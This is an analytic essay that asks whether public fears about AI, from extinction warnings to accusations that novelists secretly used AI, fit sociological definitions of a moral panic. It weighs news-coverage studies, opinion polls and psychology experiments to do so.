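In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix apply Cohen's model to AI. They start by noting that "AI" can mean a chatbot, a small program that helps monitor wildlife, or a superintelligence that nobody has built. Placards at protests against AI show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that talking about all this as one thing leads people to imagine a single agent with its own intentions and lose sight of the people who build and sell particular systems.

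They see much of Cohen's sequence in the response, with news reports presenting the threat in simple, frightening terms and public figures calling for exceptional measures. But they identify two departures from it. The main promoters of the alarm are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading AI companies, whereas Cohen's moral entrepreneurs stood outside the group they condemned. People also fear an imagined, humanlike version of commercial software rather than a marginal group such as the Mods.

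Cohen's definition allows for a non-human target, because the threat can be a condition or an episode. Goode and Ben-Yehuda's definition fits such a target less well, because it requires hostility towards a group. The original case was unjust largely because a magistrate could send a teenager to prison for being the wrong sort of youth. An unfair reputation cannot harm an imaginary superintelligence, so that injustice is absent when the target is one.

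Luccioni and LaCroix object to the alarm mainly because they think it protects the industry. Saying that a product could destroy civilisation implies it is very powerful, which attracts investors. While politicians discuss whether a future system might escape control, they spend less time on who owns the data, who gets the profits, and what AI companies do to workers, privacy and the electricity supply. The resulting rules may include expensive licences that only large companies can afford. Their argument draws on *Policing the Crisis*, in which Hall and colleagues wrote that elites direct public frustration towards a visible threat and away from failures of the system.

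The neglected harms are real. Luccioni and LaCroix describe protests and a lawsuit over pollution from gas turbines that Elon Musk's company xAI installed to power a data centre called Colossus 1. They cite an estimate that replacing Google's daily searches with searches by AI agents would take 200 gigawatts, almost half the average load on the American grid. Employers cited AI as the reason for more than 100,000 job cuts in the United States in 2026. Vague talk about AI can help excuse such harms. The head of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, has said that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI", but Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful to climate science are usually far smaller than the language models that companies are building data centres for.

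In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that follows automated decision-making in Europe, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies talk about enormous future dangers to make current ones seem small. He contrasts this with the method of the tobacco industry. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met to decide how to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful. They chose to ask for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

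Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. An American government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 listed risks from AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new language models, but none of them paused. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning of extinction and praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril reports that a few months later she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

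This sequence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a sudden improvement in AI could have changed what officials worried about without any lobbying. The finished AI Act also placed extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which would be a strange result if a campaign to escape regulation had succeeded. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

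The idea is older than either of these works. In spring 2023, New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* pointed out that Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried gained publicity by warning of an AI apocalypse, though it allowed that both might believe their warnings. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) discusses a version of the idea from Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two critics of the technology industry, who argue that stories about a superintelligent takeover draw attention away from the concentration of economic and computing power.

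Luccioni and LaCroix do not show that people would have focused more on present harms if they had heard less about extinction, which a claim about diversion requires. Some of their own facts count against the claim. They describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 American elections. San Francisco, the state of New York and Thailand have temporarily halted construction. These campaigns grew while warnings of extinction were in the news, and a placard that shows a killer robot beside a statistic on water use suggests that people who hold one fear can come to share the other. Experiments are a better way to find out whether alarm about extinction distracts people from present harms.

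### Who gives the warnings

Leaders of AI companies have warned of extinction, and Altman and Hassabis signed the best-known warning in 2023. It is much less clear that these leaders are the main source of the alarm. Only two of the six headlines that Luccioni and LaCroix quote to illustrate it name an AI company or its head. One of the two is about Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, which mentioned existential risks to humanity in a filing. American companies that sell shares to the public have to tell investors about serious risks, which explains this warning better than marketing does.

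Some warnings about AI are older than the companies building it. Yudkowsky founded the web forum LessWrong in 2009, and he and its users were worrying about superintelligence years before anyone could buy access to a chatbot like ChatGPT. He now wants governments to stop AI companies from building superintelligence, a ban that would destroy much of the companies' value.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, was signed by critics of Anthropic who disagree widely with each other. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The signatories include Soares of MIRI and the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI. Others are better known for work on present harms, such as Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Constantin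 (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, picked out the signatory Guillaume Verdon, who calls himself Beff Jezos online and belongs to a movement that wants AI to develop faster. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

People can sign this statement without predicting extinction. An accelerationist could sign because they think Anthropic's warnings are false, and Soares could sign because he thinks they are true and that the company ignores them. The statement shows that prominent people who fear a loss of control are publicly attacking a leading AI company. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the company's behaviour reckless, although the same organisation published the 2023 warning that industry leaders signed.

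The statement also partly supports Luccioni and LaCroix, because it says that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. Some of the critics also have financial ties to the industry. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, reports that Musk gave 10 million dollars to the Future of Life Institute, two of whose leaders signed the statement. She also recalls that researchers around the year 2000 found investors willing to fund almost anything that claimed a link to the Internet. An impressive story can therefore raise money, though the dot-com companies promised riches rather than warning of death.

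The evidence is mixed on whether raising alarm about AI benefits a company. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a study of 12,000 articles from 2025 by the media measurement company CARMA, reports that Anthropic had 4% of the coverage of AI companies, against 22% for OpenAI, and that presenting itself as the careful company had not brought it much better publicity than its rivals. The next report, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), names Anthropic the standout company of early 2026, after it clashed with the American government over military AI and export controls. In November Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

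Warnings of catastrophe evidently did not scare off Anthropic's investors, but nobody knows how much the company would have raised without the warnings. It may also have gained from looking careful, which is different from gaining from public fear. A maker of safe cars benefits from its reputation and would benefit more if people worried about crashes, but it would lose its business if that worry led a government to ban cars.

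### What is in the news

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes the panic around AI as far more extreme than the earlier backlash against social media. Studies that count articles find calmer coverage. Sanchis examined 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 and classed 47% as positive and 28% as negative. Coverage had been more positive in 2025, when the figures were 57% and 13%, but the most common story in 2026 was still about AI raising productivity. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) also found 47% positive coverage, based on researchers' coding of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies. News about business software is unlikely to discuss extinction, so the Danish figure is of little use for judging coverage of extinction warnings.

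Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, looked for the lesson implied by each news story. They used two language models to label 8,924 articles about AI from 2022 to September 2024, along with 4,000 articles on other subjects, from newspapers in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Stories with a cautionary moral were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than elsewhere. North American news was more negative in general, however, and adjusting for tone reduced the gap to 5 points. About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 41% of those on other subjects.

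A study with a larger sample separated existential risk from other dangers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 16,312 English-language articles that reported harm or danger from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. One article could count towards several categories:

| Danger reported | Share of articles |
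|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety risks, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential risks, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

These figures are evidence against part of the claim about diversion. Economic risks appeared in about a quarter of the articles and privacy in 13.6%, so labour and personal data received much more attention than extinction. But existential risk appeared in almost four times as many articles as the environment, which fits the complaint that newspapers were neglecting energy and water, at least before the opposition to data centres grew. Even so, articles about extinction may not have displaced articles about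 the environment, since editors might otherwise have used the space for an unrelated subject such as sport.

The classification is rough. A language model sorted the articles, and when Mowafak Allaham and colleagues checked about 1,000 of its labels by hand, they judged 14.6% to be plainly wrong. The results also depend on how the categories are defined. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, puts socioeconomic and environmental dangers in one category. That category ranked first, but the study does not show how little of it concerned the environment.

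Emphasis also varies with an outlet's politics. In the 27-country sample, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of their articles on AI's dangers, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. They mentioned environmental risks in 0.7%, compared with 2.4% for left-leaning outlets. If the industry's warnings were crowding out coverage of energy use, they were doing so more in right-leaning outlets.

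Company leaders mostly use the news to praise AI. Chief executives made up nearly half of the commentators in Sanchis's sample and were the most positive group. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three American newspapers, likewise found a more positive tone in articles where the only people discussing AI tools were their developers or sellers. Its articles come from the year before generative AI became popular, according to Corvinus University, so they cannot show what executives said after ChatGPT's release. Even so, both studies count somewhat against the view that industry leaders are the main promoters of alarm. They better fit an older complaint, described in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, that coverage follows industry sources and often accepts their claims about what AI can do.

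João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, journalists often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and treated its arrival as inevitable even though its effects were uncertain. Magalhães thinks this served the technology companies, because it left little room for people who wanted to stop the technology altogether. But people can fear AI without thinking it inevitable, as groups such as PauseAI do.

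### Accusations of secret AI authorship

Luccioni and LaCroix mention another alarm that much more closely resembles the Mods and Rockers. Readers, critics and rival writers have begun accusing authors of secretly using AI to write their books. In March 2026, people on social media said AI had written most of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, estimated the share at about 78%. Hachette cancelled the American edition and stopped selling the book in Britain. Ballard denied using AI to write it and said an editor had used AI to revise an earlier, self-published version. These details come from 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *WIRED*.

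That July, Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Dallas, lost a two-book deal worth $2.4 million, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). Fourteen bidders had competed for his crime novel before rumours spread that it read like AI writing. His agents withdrew the book, saying they could no longer confirm how he had written it and that his account had changed in some respects. Falade offered time-stamped drafts, notes and WhatsApp messages as evidence. In an interview quoted in Illingworth's *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (2026), he called himself "completely innocent" and said nobody had asked him anything.

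In September Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-born novelist in Québec, won France's Prix du roman Fnac. The same day an anonymous account called "Balance ton Claude", roughly "Denounce your Claude", announced that the AI detector Pangram had attributed almost all of the winning novel to a machine. The columnist Samuel Fitoussi soon said the account was his. According to Kahl (2026), in *The Author Who Never Used AI*, Fitoussi believed that a long-standing moral pact bound writers to their readers, and worried that books by machines were undermining it. This is a threat to moral order, because breaking the pact harms only readers who care who wrote a novel. Publishers also have a material worry, since American copyright law doesn't protect text that a machine produced without enough human authorship.

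The five criteria for a moral panic give different results for the two alarms:

| Criterion | Warnings of extinction | Accusations of secret AI authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Met | Met within the book world |
| Hostility | Partly met, mainly against companies | Met, against individual writers |
| Consensus | Partly met | Partly met |
| Disproportionality | Unproven | Met in some cases |
| Volatility | Mostly not met | Too early to say |

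Concern is the easiest criterion to score. A substantial number of people worry about extinction, as the many signatures on public statements show, even though it gets little news coverage. Worry about hidden AI authorship is strong enough that several companies now sell writers software that records their drafts and keystrokes.

The alarms differ more clearly in hostility. People who warn of extinction are often angry at AI companies, and activists have thrown acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, although that attack may have been more about local grievances or energy than extinction. By Cohen's standards, a company worth $1.5 trillion is a poor folk devil because it can hire lawyers and lobby governments, while a first-time novelist is much more vulnerable. Luccioni and LaCroix report that accusations of using AI have fallen disproportionately on Black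 and other nonwhite authors, and on newcomers without a recognisable style. Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026), in *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It*, adds that publishers freely use AI for marketing copy and rejection letters while writers face disgrace for using it. Andrea Bartz, a bestselling novelist, feared a witch hunt as soon as she heard about *Shy Girl*.

People do not fully agree about either threat. Experts disagree about whether AI could ever escape control, and Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), which summarises Bareis and colleagues' review of 81 papers, describes many claims about existential risk as bold but unsubstantiated. Dislike of AI is widespread in the arts. In one survey cited by Luccioni and LaCroix, 99% of the visual artists questioned disliked it and 85% refused to use it. But people who agree that AI is bad for art may still disagree about whether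 a particular author has cheated, and the Authors Guild opposes forcing writers to prove their innocence.

Extinction warnings have lasted too long to look like a typical panic. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) finds that risks from AI have been a persistent subject in *The Wall Street Journal* since 2016. That finding covers every kind of AI risk, however, and particular fears come and go. In CARMA's samples, the loss of human oversight was the leading danger in 2025 but gave way in early 2026 to cybercrime, misinformation and other nearer threats. The authorship scandals began suddenly, as the scare over the Mods did, but they are less than a year old and may continue as long as people can use AI to write.

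Disproportionality is the hardest criterion to score. For extinction, nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger to compare with the alarm. Whether a machine wrote a passage should be easier to establish, but Luccioni and LaCroix argue that AI detection tools are unreliable, citing evidence that some are biased against non-native speakers. Some tools have improved. Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?* (2025) cites a University of Chicago test in which the company's software wrongly flagged 0.08% of human-written news articles, or about eight in every 10,000. At that rate, people who check thousands of books could still wrongly accuse a few authors. The test was on news articles, and fiction may be harder to judge. Even a correct result would not settle Ballard's case, because it could not show whether she or her editor had used the AI.

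The reaction was excessive in at least one respect, because Falade lost his deal without anybody establishing that AI had written his book. His agents did have reason to doubt him, since his account had changed. Friedman (2026), in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, finds that writers' panic online bears little resemblance to what happens at literary agencies and publishers. This suggests that accusations may be rarer than many writers believe.

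A high score would not show that the accusers were wrong. Fitoussi's campaign had a catchy name, a public target and a threatened moral code, but none of these is evidence about how Orélien wrote his novel. In their coverage of the Internet, the same British newspapers used excitable language both to predict a nation of computer addicts and to write about child pornography online. Jenkins later found far more of this pornography than he had expected, and only an investigation like his could show which fear was well founded.

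## Surveys and experiments on the threats people see in AI

Most Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI. Many expect it to escape human control or destroy humanity, and many think it will make people less creative and worse at forming relationships. Polls are a better guide to how common each fear is than public warnings, because the people who sign those warnings are a small and unusual group. Experiments can show what increases or reduces a fear.

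### Creativity, friendship and extinction

A June 2025 YouGov poll of 1,112 American adult citizens allows a fair comparison of the two kinds of fear because it asked the same people about both on the same scale. Of the respondents, 16% were very concerned about AI causing the end of the human race on Earth, and another 27% were somewhat concerned. But 49% were very concerned that AI would diminish human creativity and drive, and 46% that it would reduce face-to-face contact. Strong concern about these moral-order threats was about three times as common as strong concern about extinction. The two kinds of threat overlap somewhat, since less face-to-face contact can make people lonely, and loneliness can damage their health.

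Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports similar pessimism among 5,023 adults that same month. Of these, 53% said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 16% said it would improve it. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50% and 5%. While 66% wanted AI to help develop new medicines, 73% said it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Wanting to keep AI out of religion doesn't necessarily mean fearing it, because someone can think a chatbot shouldn't give religious advice without expecting it to do much harm.

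The survey also asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high, 57% of the sample, to give their main reason in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports that 27% of this group wrote that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned the accuracy of information, 17% people's ability to control AI, and 11% crime and other malicious uses. The control category includes more than fear of losing control to a rogue machine. For example, one man feared that society would regulate AI too slowly to prevent upheaval. Because people gave only their main reason, someone who wrote about laziness may also have feared extinction.

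People who use AI report much less damage to themselves than the public expects AI to do to society. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, about half of whom used chatbots. Only 7% of all adults said chatbots hurt their own relationships, while 6% said they helped and 35% said they did neither. Twice as many said chatbots helped their creativity as said they hurt it. British newspapers in the 1990s similarly described the Internet's worst effects as still to come. But people may not notice their own decline, and the worst effects could fall on children, whom Pew did not survey.

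Material worries are at least as common as moral ones. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, each of about 1,300 adults, on the effects people expect AI to have over the next ten years. In February and March, 43% expected a negative effect on the creative arts and 48% on mental health. In June and July, 58% expected a negative effect on jobs and 69% on privacy. Young people have become more pessimistic about work. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

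### From 27% to 73%

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction from AI vary widely. YouGov (2023) asked about it that April, soon after GPT-4 appeared, and again in 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a later YouGov survey for Yahoo News. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll by the magazine The Argument. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the highest figure.

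| Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 adults | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | The same | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is humanity to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
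| September 2026 | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Part of the variation comes from the questions, which the table paraphrases. Questions about concern and likelihood can get different answers, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can call it unlikely and still be very concerned. Quinnipiac's question was the easiest to answer yes to, because many things could threaten human survival but probably never will. The poll also followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents.

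The gap between 53% and 27% is harder to explain, since both questions asked how likely the outcome was. The Argument polled registered voters rather than all adults, but that alone is unlikely to halve the number. Small differences in wording or in earlier questions may greatly change the answers of people who have never thought much about the subject. It would be unwise to quote any one of these figures as the share of Americans who believe in extinction from AI.

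In the October 2025 survey, 63% thought AI was likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it, ten points more than thought it would destroy humanity. At least some people evidently imagine humanity surviving a loss of control. But when the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Both answers describe harm to humanity, so respondents disagreed mostly about who would cause it.

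Few people treat the danger as urgent. Only 6% of the voters in the poll Jain describes named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI off the list. These voters may think extinction is far away or that nobody can prevent it, or they may not quite believe the answer they gave the pollster. Among people in the October 2025 survey who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. By Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria, concern about extinction is therefore widespread but not very intense, which is unusual for a moral panic.

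Surveys also commonly measure agreement with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two earlier surveys that used its wording. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. People can agree that a danger deserves attention without thinking it will probably happen, so the 70% figure is compatible with a much smaller share expecting extinction.

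### Liberals and conservatives

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023. The latest figures, from September 2026, are 44% for conservatives and 61% for liberals. If the fear of extinction were mainly a disguised defence of tradition, conservatives should feel it most, as they narrowly did in 2023 but no longer do.

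Another YouGov survey, of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March 2026, asked about technology in general. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to worry about its effect on moral values (75% to 63%). Democrats were more likely to worry that some technology would end the human race (46% to 37%). This is evidence that the two fears are distinct, but not strong evidence, because liberals also have a moral order to defend. They may, for instance, object to machines that imitate artists.

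Progress in AI alone doesn't easily explain the change among liberals, because conservatives' answers barely changed over the same three years. Some liberals may have come to distrust AI companies or the government that is supposed to regulate them. If so, part of the rise reflects politics, though distrusting a regulator is also a sensible reason to think a dangerous technology has become more dangerous.

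### What AI researchers expect

The best-known survey of experts dates from late 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the median answer was 5% or 10%.

Those numbers are estimates of the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", though people often quote them as estimates of extinction alone. A researcher who answered 10% might have imagined everyone dying, or everyone living comfortably under machines that nobody could overrule. The survey combined a physical harm with a loss that may be partly moral, so its results can't be separated into the two. It also took place before AI agents could do a day's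 work on their own, so researchers may think differently now.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is a smaller survey of 111 AI experts and the reasons for their views. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Asked for the top misconception about such risks, one expert named the belief that they are impossible. Another thought people wrongly expected a rogue AI instead of structural harms that build up slowly. A third wanted more attention to "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and a fourth wrote that the current approach would not lead to general AI.

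These answers show that experts who agree AI could be catastrophic may have different catastrophes in mind, like the people who signed the 2023 statement. The answers were selected, so they do not show how common each view is.

### Realistic and symbolic threat

In psychology, integrated threat theory, also called intergroup threat theory, separates the fears more carefully than most polls do. Walter and Cookie Stephan developed it to explain prejudice between groups. It distinguishes realistic threats, which are perceived dangers to a group's safety and resources, from symbolic threats, which are perceived dangers to its identity and values. For example, someone who opposes immigration because newcomers might take jobs perceives a realistic threat, while someone who objects that newcomers worship differently perceives a symbolic one.

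A perceived threat can be "realistic" in this sense even if it is unfounded. A man who wrongly believes that immigrants have raised the murder rate still perceives a realistic threat. The category covers more than physical harm because the theory counts a group's economic and political power among its resources, so human disempowerment would be a realistic threat even if everyone stayed fed and healthy.

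Researchers study robots and AI by treating the machines as the rival group. In 2017, Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck had participants watch a video of robots and then rate statements about the threats robots pose. The statements on realistic threat were about robots taking jobs and endangering human safety. Those on symbolic threat, which the researchers called identity threat, were about robots blurring the line between humans and machines or making humans less unique. Participants who saw robots that could disregard human commands reported more of both kinds of threat than those who saw robots that could not.

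This result matters for warnings about loss of control. A machine that ignores orders may hurt somebody and may also offend people's belief that they ought to be in charge. The same fact about the robots raised both fears, so nobody could tell from a viewer's alarm alone which fear had caused it.

Other features of a machine seem to affect identity more directly. In a 2016 study, Francesco Ferrari and colleagues showed people pictures of robots and found that they saw the most humanlike ones as the greatest threat to human distinctiveness. A lifelike face does not make a robot stronger or better at taking jobs. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has no face, but people may find its conversation unsettling for similar reasons.

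*Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, a study by the Sentience Institute, tested realistic threat and identity threat as separate predictors of whether people think AI systems deserve moral consideration. Neither was among the strongest predictors. Better ones included being a science fiction fan, feeling positive emotions towards AI, and substratism (prejudice against minds because of the material they run on).

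These scales are less useful for studying fear of extinction because they average answers about jobs with answers about safety. Someone who fears losing their job can get the same score as someone who fears being killed by AI. A researcher who wants to know how many people fear being killed has to report the answers to that question separately.

### Would people still object if AI did no harm?

Researchers can also distinguish the two concerns by asking people directly whether they would still object if AI did no harm. Suppose two people oppose using AI to dispatch ambulances. One fears physical harm because the system might send ambulances to the wrong address, and should drop the objection if it proves more accurate than human dispatchers. The other sees a threat to moral order because they think a machine should never decide who gets help first, and would still object however accurate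 the system was.

Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues used this approach in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that grew from two studies to four between 2025 and 2026. They surveyed representative samples of Americans about uses of AI including art, legal advice, chatbots and romantic companions. Most people did not oppose these uses, but most of those who did said their views would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. In the early version, most opponents of AI art, companions and legal tools said this.

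The researchers also found about as much moral language about AI as about vaccines and genetically modified food in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, with surges after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. They then invited earlier participants to do a grading task in which using AI could benefit them. Participants whose moral opposition was one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. Some had completed the first survey more than a year and a half earlier, so their answers did not reflect a passing mood.

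This is good evidence that much opposition to everyday AI is moral, but the opponents may still be rational and may also have practical reasons. Some people may not accept the premise that AI will prove harmless, because it sounds like something an AI company would say. An illustrator may object that a company trained its image generator on her work without paying her, and making the generator more useful would not undo that wrong.

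An earlier study of genetically modified food found the same pattern. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported in 2016 that 64% of Americans opposed it, and that 71% of these opponents would oppose it whatever the risks and benefits. Inbar later worked on the AI research too. The finding cannot settle a dispute about whether the food is safe, because the case that approved crops are safe to eat rests on tests of the crops and would be just as strong if every opponent had weighed the evidence.

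A more important limit is that the AI studies covered particular products, most of which nobody expects to cause a catastrophe, so their findings may not apply to warnings of catastrophe. The same person may oppose an AI companion on moral grounds but fear a superintelligence for practical reasons. To test this, researchers would have to ask people who fear extinction whether they would accept a superintelligence that was proven safe.

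Some public positions on powerful AI do depend on safety. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Someone worried about physical harm would ask for the safety condition. The condition about public support is different, because most people might not want even a perfectly safe machine. In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, which does not necessarily mean they had ruled it out forever.

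Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March about relying on AI to read medical scans if it were proven more accurate than a human. Of those surveyed, 81% preferred a combination of AI and a human, 14% a human alone and 3% AI alone. The 14% seem most likely to have a moral objection. The 81% may just have the practical, and possibly correct, view that two readers will catch more tumours than one.

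People can object on purely moral grounds even to AI that kills. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, measures what it calls principled opposition to lethal autonomy. Respondents rate how far they agree that a human must always control decisions to kill, that autonomous weapons break basic moral rules, and that using them is wrong. The scale is designed to exclude opposition that depends on results, such as the number of civilians killed, so someone could score highly while believing that autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

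### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Luccioni and LaCroix, among others, suspect that alarm about extinction diverts attention from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether this happens to individuals in three preregistered online survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then measured how concerned people were about different dangers.

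Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which suggests that attention to AI's dangers is not a fixed quantity. Participants generally worried much more about immediate harms than about existential risk.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction theory but do not cover institutions. A reader can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to take them off one job to put them on another. The review cites Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The experiments also cannot rule out a slow effect, because reading a few headlines is much milder than spending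 years among people who talk about extinction.

Describing the dangers of AI in more detail may have little effect on people's general level of worry. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study in which Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better reasoning, asked 403 Americans about 16 possible dangers. About half read a one-sentence definition of each danger, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. On a scale from 0 to 4, average concern was only 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

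This does not contradict Hoes and Gilardi. Everyone in the smaller study was given at least a short account of every danger, so it tested the effect of more detail rather than of hearing about extinction. With about 200 people in each group, it could also have missed a small effect. But if vivid description were enough to start a panic about AI, several paragraphs about killer drones and superintelligence should have had a larger effect.

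### A virtual town under threat

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, December 2025) placed 25 simulated people in a virtual town and used a large language model to generate what each said and did. The researchers simulated people because it would be unethical to make real ones believe for days that their neighbours want to kill them. They divided the simulated people into two groups and varied realistic and symbolic threat independently, so that a group might face either, both or neither.

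The researchers created a threat by repeatedly adding statements to what each character perceived and remembered. A character in the realistic condition might receive the sentence "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", and one in the symbolic condition a sentence about its traditions. Over three simulated days, the characters made plans, talked and sometimes attacked or insulted members of the other group.

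Realistic threat increased hostile acts about twice as much as symbolic threat did (coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16). Symbolic threat increased hostility by making characters favour their own group, but only when there was no realistic threat. Peaceful contact with the other group reduced hostility in the following hour.

If people behaved like this, fear for their safety would do more to turn them against a folk devil than fear for their values would. That would count against the view that a fear of physical harm cannot become a moral panic. It would also fit the history of AIDS, in which fear of infection and hostility to gay men grew together.

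Simulated characters are weak evidence about people, however. The language model learned from human writing, which includes novels about feuding families and probably psychologists' papers on threat. It may have reproduced what people write about threatened groups, which can differ from what threatened people do. All 25 characters ran on the same model, so their responses were not as independent as those of 25 people would be. None of the characters could be hurt. The researchers also told them how they felt, which left out the most important step in a real panic, when people come to believe in the threat.

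The ranking of the two threats varied somewhat between tests, even within the simulation's model. In a separate test, Abdurahman and colleagues directly pushed the model's internal activity towards the pattern associated with each threat. Symbolic threat then raised hostility by 0.78 standard deviations and realistic threat by 0.55. The researchers present their method as a complement to studies of humans, and it is a reasonable way to find ideas worth testing on people. But the results are two steps removed from how people react to AI, because a model stood in for people and the threat came from a rival group of townspeople.

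### Two fears in one person

Most of these methods try to sort fears about AI, which is difficult because people who worry more about one threat tend to worry more about others. In the Clearer Thinking study, all 16 concerns were positively correlated with one another, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers. Someone who worried more than average about superintelligence probably also worried more than average about people falling in love with chatbots. De Mello and colleagues likewise found that one general moral attitude best explained people's views of different uses of AI.

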